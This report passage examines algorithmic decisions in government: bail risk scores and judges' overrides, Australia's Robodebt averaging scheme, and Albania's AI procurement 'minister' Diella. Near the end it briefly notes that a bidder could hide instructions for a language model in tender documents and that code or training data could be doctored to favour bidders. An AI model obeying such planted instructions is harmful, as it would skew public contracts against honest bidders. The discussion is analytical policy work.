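In a later, more cautious analysis of the New York data, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Giving an algorithm only the kinds of case where they made those mistakes was an improvement, however one weighed jailing defendants against misconduct by those released. Whether giving it every case was an improvement depended on that weighting.

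### Do judges improve on the score by overruling it?

In practice judges keep the final say, usually on the grounds that they may know something the software doesn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether they do, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants, but judges released over half of those. Judges also jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing.

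A judge may overrule the score because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which wouldn't make her worse at predicting. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated the missing results by extending a line across the judges, as in the example above. On average, overruling the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

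The more and less accurate judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overruled the algorithm about as often. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges put too much weight on things like an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little on the warnings that court officers had added to the file. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

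Different priorities, such as caring about violence more than missed hearings, probably explain little of the "bad" judges' performance, because Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones. A more serious limit is that these judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing of under five minutes in which the defendant appeared by video. Judges who talk to people at length might learn more that is useful, or more that is misleading.

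### Does giving judges the score help?

The cleanest way to find out is to give judges the score in a randomly chosen set of cases and withhold it in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, and analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

Random assignment makes it possible to answer this question despite the missing results. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 defendants without the score and 1,000 similar defendants with it, and releases 750 from each group. Of those released, 600 behave well in the group without the score and 610 in the group with it. Nobody knows how many in each group would have behaved well if released, but the number should be about the same in both because the defendants were assigned at random. So with the score, about ten fewer people faced cash bail when they would have behaved well without it.

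In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. It had little room to improve her decisions because it changed so few of them. Her decisions matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases when she hadn't seen it and about 75% when she had, and she set cash bail about a quarter of the time either way.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that, if the recommendation had been final, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, particularly on nonwhite defendants. When they had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, decide the same cases, it was also too harsh. Today's models reason far better, but they would have little more information if given the same twelve facts about each defendant.

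How much the extra harshness matters depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the score in the trial if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For new violent offences, the threshold was only 0.35 times as bad as a release that leads to one. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

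Recommendations can still change decisions, sometimes for reasons unrelated to prediction. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that adding a recommendation changed what judges did even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that following official advice protects judges from some of the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

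Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior afterward. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In both cases the judge kept formal authority, but whoever designed the recommendations gained some of the real authority, because following them had become the safe choice.

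### How these results fit together

Judges did worse than an algorithm in two cities and better than one in Wisconsin, but much of the difference may come from how the studies were designed. The city studies compared judges with an algorithm that jailed the same number of people, so they tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested an algorithm's recommendations as issued, with a cut-off chosen by local officials. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%.

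Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would miss court. A rule that sets cash bail for 36 of the 100 must do so unnecessarily for at least 16, even if it ranks everyone perfectly by risk. With the same perfect ranking, setting bail for 25 would be unnecessary for only 5. A badly chosen cut-off can therefore make a good risk score look worse than a mediocre judge. This may not fully explain the Wisconsin result, but it means the trial does not show that the judge was better at identifying risky defendants.

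More sophisticated software is a less likely explanation, because Angelova and colleagues found that their city's simple points system predicted misconduct almost as well as an algorithm like Kleinberg's. Which judges were studied may matter more. If one judge in ten can beat the algorithm, a trial in a single county could easily have involved one of them.

It is easier to explain why giving judges the score did not help. Kleinberg's gains came from a simulation in which the algorithm decided every case. Judges who receive advice follow some of it and reject the rest, and if they are not good at choosing which advice to reject, most of the gain disappears. Laboratory experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review show the same pattern. In one, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but still much worse than the algorithm.

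### Whether a human check makes a flawed system safe

Many governments let officials use algorithms on condition that a person can overrule them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and guidelines and concluded that this condition often does harm. He argues that people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, so adding a person doesn't correct its errors. But officials can answer critics by promising a human check, and so they put tools into use that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

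Part of his evidence concerns automation bias. People miss problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Explanations can make it worse, because people tend to trust a recommendation more when they are given a reason for it, even when the recommendation is wrong. In experiments, people who saw a risk score also gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider.

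Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 sentencing case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of doubts about COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but allowed judges to use it as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change some sentences, which requires it to be good enough to do so, and that by relying on judges' discretion the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

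He also worries about blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system. In terms of meaningful human control, Detroit could hold the officers responsible, but they were not the people best placed to prevent the mistake.

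The bail studies only partly support Green. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. Judges often overrule the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing faded over time. This is a fair reply to fears of automation bias in court, although the Kentucky results show that judges do sometimes rely on a recommendation. But overruling the scores often doesn't make judges a good check on them. Green also argues that people overrule algorithms badly, and the finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is strong evidence for that.

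The 10% of judges who did better are the best evidence against him, since they show that a person can add something. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them, so a court that let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would probably pick some of the wrong people. Teaching all judges which facts deserve attention may be more practical.

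Another reply is that better design could help. If people have to make a provisional decision before they see the machine's advice, they rely less on that advice when it is wrong. Green accepts that this is promising and calls the limits of better oversight an open question. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people trust and like such systems less than ones that just show them the answer.

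*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* makes a good case for letting people overrule a score when the data are wrong or the case is very unusual. A judge who notices that a criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name has a decisive reason to overrule the score. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania caught many of their algorithm's errors. But judges in the city Angelova studied overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, which is far too often for wrong data and very unusual cases to be the main reason.

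Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so, and then get public approval. He doesn't want to leave the algorithm in charge, but people would put more of their effort into choosing and reviewing the system and less into watching it case by case.

### What the error rate leaves out

Even a perfect count of a tool's errors may not show who bears them. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in one group would miss court, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of whom would miss court, and 25 in the second, 15 of whom would. Its flags are right 60% of the time in both groups. But it wrongly flags a third of the people in the first group who would have appeared (20 of 60), and only an eighth in the second (10 of 80). How often flags are right and how often reliable people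 are wrongly flagged are both reasonable measures of fairness. Except in very unusual circumstances, no tool can equalize both when the groups' underlying rates differ, and choosing between them is a political decision.

The data are also biased. A new arrest is a stand-in for a new crime, but many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on where the police are looking. A tool could predict arrests accurately in a heavily policed district and still exaggerate how dangerous its residents are. Missed court dates are a better measure because they depend less on the police.

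Measuring accuracy also doesn't show whether a defendant can find out why he is in jail and challenge the reason. Anyone with the instructions can work out a simple points score by hand, but the company behind COMPAS has published little about how the tool works. Judges' explanations aren't always reliable either. In studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, bail judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Still, a defendant's lawyer can question a judge's stated reasons on appeal.

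All these comparisons take the aim of bail as given. They count missed hearings and new arrests, but not the job or flat a defendant may lose by spending three weeks in jail. Other court decisions have several aims. A judge passing sentence may consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so two judges who agree on that risk can still disagree about the sentence.

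## Robodebt: an automated policy that raised unlawful debts in Australia

In bail courts, software advises a judge, who makes the decision. The Australian government went further between 2015 and 2019 with a scheme the press called Robodebt. It relied on a computer calculation to establish that people on welfare owed it money, and left them to prove otherwise. The debts were often wrong and had no legal basis, and the scheme ran for more than four years even though government lawyers had raised doubts before it began.

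The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of how the scheme began, worked and ended.

### From the data match to the debt notice

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law. People on benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. Employers separately reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single figure for the whole year.

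Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years, but a mismatch used to be only a reason to look further. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to give details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. Under Robodebt the process became:

1. Software compared the employer's figure with what the person had declared.
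2. If the figures differed, a letter told the person to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the person didn't reply, agreed with the figure or couldn't explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given.
4. Wherever this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. It then added up the overpayments and issued a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
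5. The government took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Human Services no longer examined a person's file or asked their employer before raising a debt. It deliberately left the phone number of its compliance staff off the letters and told those staff to direct people to the website. Many letters went to old addresses. People had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months.

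The government planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, that would have taken 43 years. After the full launch in September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week.

### How averaging creates a debt that does not exist

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting zero earnings each fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and calculates her earnings as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

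To see what this costs her, take a made-up benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

| | Income per fortnight on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |

The software concludes that she was overpaid by A$5,850. With the 10% penalty she gets a bill for A$6,435, and she owes nothing.

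The yearly total is right, but her benefit depends on when she earned the money. If her employer had given the dates she worked, the average would have been A$2,000 a fortnight over 13 fortnights when she wasn't on benefit, and no debt would have appeared. Averaging is also accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who go on and off benefit tend to have casual or short-term jobs, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

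Even if she replied to the letter and truthfully confirmed on the website that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the software would average the figure. The website didn't warn her of this, and the debt notice didn't explain the calculation. By 27 January 2017, according to Human Services, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Robodebt did not need advanced AI. A clerk could do the sum in a minute, and staff ran an early version of the scheme by hand in 2015. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry describing the software as a rigid set of business rules that could take only predefined actions. Automation made it easy to apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

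### Who set the goal, and what happened to the warnings

The government elected in 2013 had promised to control spending and reduce debt. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services at the end of 2014 and later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Ministers set the goal of saving money, and Human Services officials came up with Robodebt as a way to do it. It was the largest part of a package that the government expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

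Evidence that the method was wrong began to arrive before cabinet had even seen it.

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact | The government launched the scheme without properly evaluating them |
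| December 2016 | The media reported wrong debts, and the main welfare charities' council wrote to the minister | Human Services repaired parts of the system, and ministers defended it |
| Early 2017 | The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, asked about the law | Social Services gave him a false explanation |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging |
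| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging wasn't permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave similar advice | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

In the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, the government always had the power to intervene. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make repairs, and averaging ended when ministers finally decided to end it.

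Errors were hard to detect, partly because of the scheme's design. The software treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt, so it didn't distinguish people who had never received the letter from people who owed money. If a frightened person paid a debt they didn't owe, the payment counted towards the scheme's savings. Errors came to light only when someone challenged the debt, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at the level where most of these people won.

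Still, many warnings reached officials, who had reasons not to act on them. Admitting the problem meant giving up the forecast savings and perhaps repaying what the government had already collected. The ombudsman's inquiry made later warnings easier to dismiss. When the ombudsman asked for the 2014 legal advice, Social Services sent it but incorrectly said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concerns. His report of April 2017 concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers used it against critics for the next two years.

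According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million in payments. The class action's lawyers later appealed for more because the Royal Commission had found that officials tried to mislead investigators. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Claimants who choose a fixed sum should be paid by March 2027, and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028.

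*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, by Garbutt-Young, reports that about 450,000 people were affected and about 125,000 registered for the settlement money, an average of A$3,800 each. Some of those affected went without food, and some died by suicide. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving notices, and criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

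### Did leaders lose control, or use a machine to avoid scrutiny?

Robodebt can look like a case of officials losing control of an automated system. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match. Staff also struggled with it, and Human Services had to hire many temporary workers to handle enquiries. The scheme never saved as much as forecast. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

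But even if engineers had fixed all those faults, the woman in the example would still have received her bill, because officials had designed the software to use averaging. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could handle. Even this seems too kind, since some of the people involved had received legal advice on what was wrong.

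The Royal Commission concluded that officials had gone to great lengths to deliver savings for ministers, and that some had been dishonest to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. It also blamed Morrison, who had signed a document in February 2015 warning that the scheme would need a change in the law. The inquiry found that he should have asked why the cabinet proposal, a few weeks later, said no change was needed.

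The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined some of the same events and was less critical of Morrison. It investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found serious corrupt conduct by two former senior officials. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 about averaging, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions to the investigation can't be used in a criminal court.

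Morrison's position, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission explains it, closely resembled that of the minister with 400 items to approve. Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. Cabinet's spending committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and it worked from the finance department's summaries and paid little attention to the attached proposals. Ministers took department heads' signatures as a guarantee that the details were in order. The Commission thinks that if Morrison had asked about the law, his department would probably have assured him that the scheme complied. By then several officials had persuaded themselves that the scheme was nothing new, because Human Services had long used averaging. Under the old system, though, averaging was a last resort, and an officer had to look for better evidence first.

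Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* attacks the investigation for questioning its 39 witnesses in private and accepting self-serving accounts. Much of the evidence about how ministers worked did come from Morrison. A corruption inquiry is also limited because it examines whether people were honest, and an honest minister may still have very little control. If the Anti-Corruption Commission is right, cabinet had formal authority over Robodebt, but the officials who wrote the papers already had much of the real authority before any of the software ran.

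The view that leaders lost control fits the ministers of early 2015 fairly well, though they lost it to officials. It doesn't fit the period after December 2016, when newspapers were reporting many wrong debts and ministers chose to defend the scheme. The evidence from then on better supports the view that the system was doing roughly what leaders wanted and they preferred not to examine it. That doesn't prove they knew it was unlawful. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first class action settlement in 2021, thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was illegal. He preferred to assume "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy, though he was writing two years before the Royal Commission reported.

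Automation made it easier to avoid checking whether each debt was real. Previously, an officer had to be satisfied of that before raising a debt. The software raised debts without anyone having to make that judgement, and those who answered for the scheme in parliament could point to the system, the department or the ombudsman.

### Legal remedies in Australia and Europe

The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. It also recommended that departments tell people when a decision is automated, publish the rules the software follows and give people a clear way to seek review, and that a separate body audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations in full or in principle. The changes to budget proposals are in place, but a general law on automated decisions is not. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI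 tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, November 2026), a Vietnamese news report, said that the government had given no date for a draft law and that a member of parliament, Kate Chaney, had introduced her own bill. It also described a tool that sets how much home care older Australians receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessors aren't allowed to correct the result.

Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. He is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice.

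The European Union has tried to give people a right to a human decision through Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

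Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't explain the calculation in detail and said the decision was the bank's. The court ruled that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its calculation, and responsibility would fall on the bank, which couldn't explain it.

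In effect, the court considered who had real authority, not just formal authority. It didn't say how strongly someone must rely on a score for that to matter, and agreement rates can't answer that question, because the bail judge in Wisconsin agreed with the score almost as often when she hadn't seen it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of "high-risk" systems to make it possible for the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The bail research suggests, however, that reviewers often fail to correct a machine even when they can. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

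The Act lists reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use. But it isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have applied to Robodebt. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, and could have forced Human Services to put an officer back on each case. But an officer who applied the averaging rule would have produced the same debt, as staff did in 2015.

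A legal challenge to the rule itself ended Robodebt. Two recipients disputed their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In the second case, the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

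## Albania's AI minister and the question of who may hold office

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced a piece of software called Diella as a member of his cabinet, a status nobody had claimed for Robodebt's software. Its job was to oversee every public tender, in which companies bid for government contracts. Tirana Times (2025) reported Rama's promise that nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

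The promise addressed a real problem for Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030. In its annual reports, the European Commission keeps citing corruption in state purchasing. But more than a year after the promise, there is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender.

### What Diella is and what it does

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's website for public services. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a cabinet web page quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. AKSHI, the government's information technology agency, developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the "minister" has no building,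 staff or budget of its own.

Diella isn't legally a minister either. The president's decree naming Albania's 16 new ministers leaves it out. An earlier decree, of 12 September, had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the AI ministry, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*.

A week after the announcement, officials played parliament a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. The avatar said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Rama was more modest when he later presented a platform that will use AI to process grant applications from start-ups. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. That may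 be true in law but prove wrong in practice, as happened with SCHUFA's credit scores.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not put it in the cabinet. The constitution's rules on who may be a minister therefore didn't apply to it.

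The judges added that a public body cannot use a technological tool to create, extend or transfer legal powers. The official who holds the power always remains responsible for anything done through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

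ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court rejected the request because it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen. The ruling therefore does not make AI ministers constitutional. If a government actually gave software a minister's powers, whether that was constitutional would still be an open question, though the court's remarks suggest that the government would lose.

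The work on tenders has gone slowly. In February 2026 an Albanian IT expert said there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). By August the government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but had not fully set out how it would oversee tenders (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). In September the head of the Public Procurement Agency told reporters the project was still in development and officials had only just drafted the technical specifications.

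On 17 November Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing and announced a second AI system, Gjoni. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) describes Gjoni as a virtual assistant for procurement. The plan is for AI to analyse risks and prepare documents. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, bidders will no longer have to gather paperwork, because Diella will manage a virtual file on each business. These tasks could be useful, but they give AI much less authority than choosing the winners would. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama also said anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand.

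### The investigation of the agency behind it

AKSHI, which built and runs Diella, is at the centre of a large corruption case. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) have examined 19 of its tenders, together worth up to about €59 million. They allege that a criminal group fixed the winners in advance and inflated the prices, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

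AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, face charges of violating equal treatment in tenders and taking part in a structured criminal group. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect them of using unlawful tender criteria to favour certain companies. Prosecutors also accuse two businessmen of intimidating rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. They suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

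None of this has been proved in court. Karçanaj and Delibashi deny the accusations, and so does Ergys Agasi, one of the two businessmen, according to Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* (2026). A court ordered house arrest for senior AKSHI officials in December 2025. As of mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged several people but indicted nobody. Police caught Agasi on 26 August after months of searching. Karçanaj is no longer under house arrest, but in November she still had to report to prosecutors regularly.

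The agency accused of rigging tenders also runs Diella, the software that is supposed to prevent this. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone has used the platform for wrongdoing.

A separate lawsuit gives some idea of how many parties have been involved in the system. The actor Anila Bisha is suing the cabinet, AKSHI, Rama and a private company that helped produce the avatar. She says she agreed to lend her face and voice to the e-Albania assistant for a year, but never agreed to their use for a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

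### How people could still rig a tender

Software can't be bribed, so using it to score bids removes the risk that the official scoring them sells the result. But scoring is only one step, and an incorruptible system would also need honest control of the specifications, the data, the software, access to the bids, and appeals.

The specifications are probably the easiest place to cheat. Suppose a ministry is buying a computer system and two companies, North and South, bid. North asks for €8 million and is rated 60 out of 100 for quality. South asks for €10 million and is rated 90. The cheapest bid gets all the points for price, and South, which costs a quarter more, gets 80% of them.

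| Weight on price and quality | North | South | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 70 + 18 = 88 | 56 + 27 = 83 | North |
| 50 and 50 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 40 + 45 = 85 | South |

The software calculates the scores correctly both times. An official who wants South to win only has to choose equal weights, which she can defend as a commitment to quality. That may be true, since the ministry may have good reasons to pay €2 million more for a better system. Nobody can tell her motive from the arithmetic. She could also require ten years' experience with similar systems, which would exclude a younger company before any scoring starts. Prosecutors allege that unlawful criteria were used at AKSHI, and a scoring program that worked correctly would have applied them.

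Data are the next weak point. If Diella keeps a file on every business, anyone who can edit the files could mark a rival's tax certificate as expired. But central files would also prevent a company from telling one ministry that it has 50 engineers and another that it has 500.

Kayser-Bril also warns, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, that people could change Diella's code or doctor its training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. He thinks this could make corruption safer than before, because no official would have to be seen choosing the wrong company. He was writing two weeks after the announcement, when nobody outside the government knew how the system would work, and Rama's later promise of manual checks partly addresses his concern. Anyone can check the sums in the table by redoing them, but that wouldn't work if a language model rated the quality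 of the bids. A bidder might even hide instructions to the model in its documents.

Access matters because bids are supposed to be secret until the deadline. An employee who can read them early can tell a friend's company what to beat, and the software can't detect that the friend won unfairly. Bidders can also agree on who will win, with the others bidding too high on purpose. AI might help most with this kind of collusion, since a program that analyses thousands of tenders could detect that the same companies keep taking turns winning.

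Finally, losing companies must be able to appeal without fear, because a process that anyone can check by hand does little good if the one company with a reason to check it is too frightened to ask for a check.

A government can make cheating harder by giving these powers to different people, as companies do when they separate those who propose decisions from those who approve them. Albania seems to have done the opposite, because AKSHI manages public databases, state IT systems and procurement processes. With independent people watching all five points, a country could probably run fairly clean tenders without an AI minister, though software might make the job cheaper and faster.

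### The argument for letting AI take political decisions

Suppose, though, that a system like Diella worked as promised. Fiona McEvoy (2019), in *Political Machines*, argues that future AI could make a range of political decisions more reliably than people can. We normally trust politicians because we expect experienced people with expert advisers to have good intuitions about what to do. McEvoy replies that much psychological research has found human judgment to be badly flawed. She concludes that if engineers build ethically robust systems, governments will have a moral obligation to consult those systems when making decisions.

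The bail research gives her first step some support, but it is less clear that the findings apply to politics, where people disagree about aims as well as facts. A bail court can count missed hearings, but no similar count would settle how much tax the rich should pay. People who disagree about that will also disagree about which system is "ethically robust".

McEvoy's conclusion also wouldn't justify an AI minister. A duty to consult a machine would justify something like the AI adviser to the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, but letting a machine hold office would require the further claim that whoever decides best has a right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund (2008) rejects this claim in *Democratic Authority*, arguing that someone may know better than you how you should live without that making them your boss.

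### Legitimacy, accountability and equal standing

*The Threat of Algocracy* (John Danaher, 2016) builds on Estlund's work to discuss "algocracy", or government by algorithm. Danaher thinks that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they are made, however good the results. The better algorithms become, the more reason governments have to rely on them, and the less ordinary people can contribute or follow. A government could refuse to use the algorithms, but it would then give up the better results. It could try to keep people properly involved, such as by having experts inspect the systems, but Danaher doubts that this would work well enough and is fairly pessimistic overall.

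One reply is that governments are already hard to understand. Few voters could explain how a central bank estimates the output gap, and a committee that awards contracts in private is more opaque than a published scoring formula. This seems right about simple formulas but is much less convincing for a large language model, whose makers cannot fully explain why it ranks one bid above another. Only something like a language model could do most of a minister's job.

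Accountability is a more practical worry. Voters can remove a human minister, parliament can question her, and a court can imprison her, but switching off Diella would punish nobody. A person can be held responsible instead, as Rama is under the decree. If he can overrule Diella, clean tenders still depend on his honesty, and if he can't, he has to answer for decisions he doesn't control.

Independent courts and central banks pose a similar problem, since ministers can't simply overrule them. Democracies cope by requiring them to publish their reasons, limiting their powers by law, and either allowing appeals or replacing their leaders after fixed terms. A government could treat an AI system in much the same way, but it would need assurance that the system's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decisions. That is hard to get from today's language models, and not always easy to get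 from judges.

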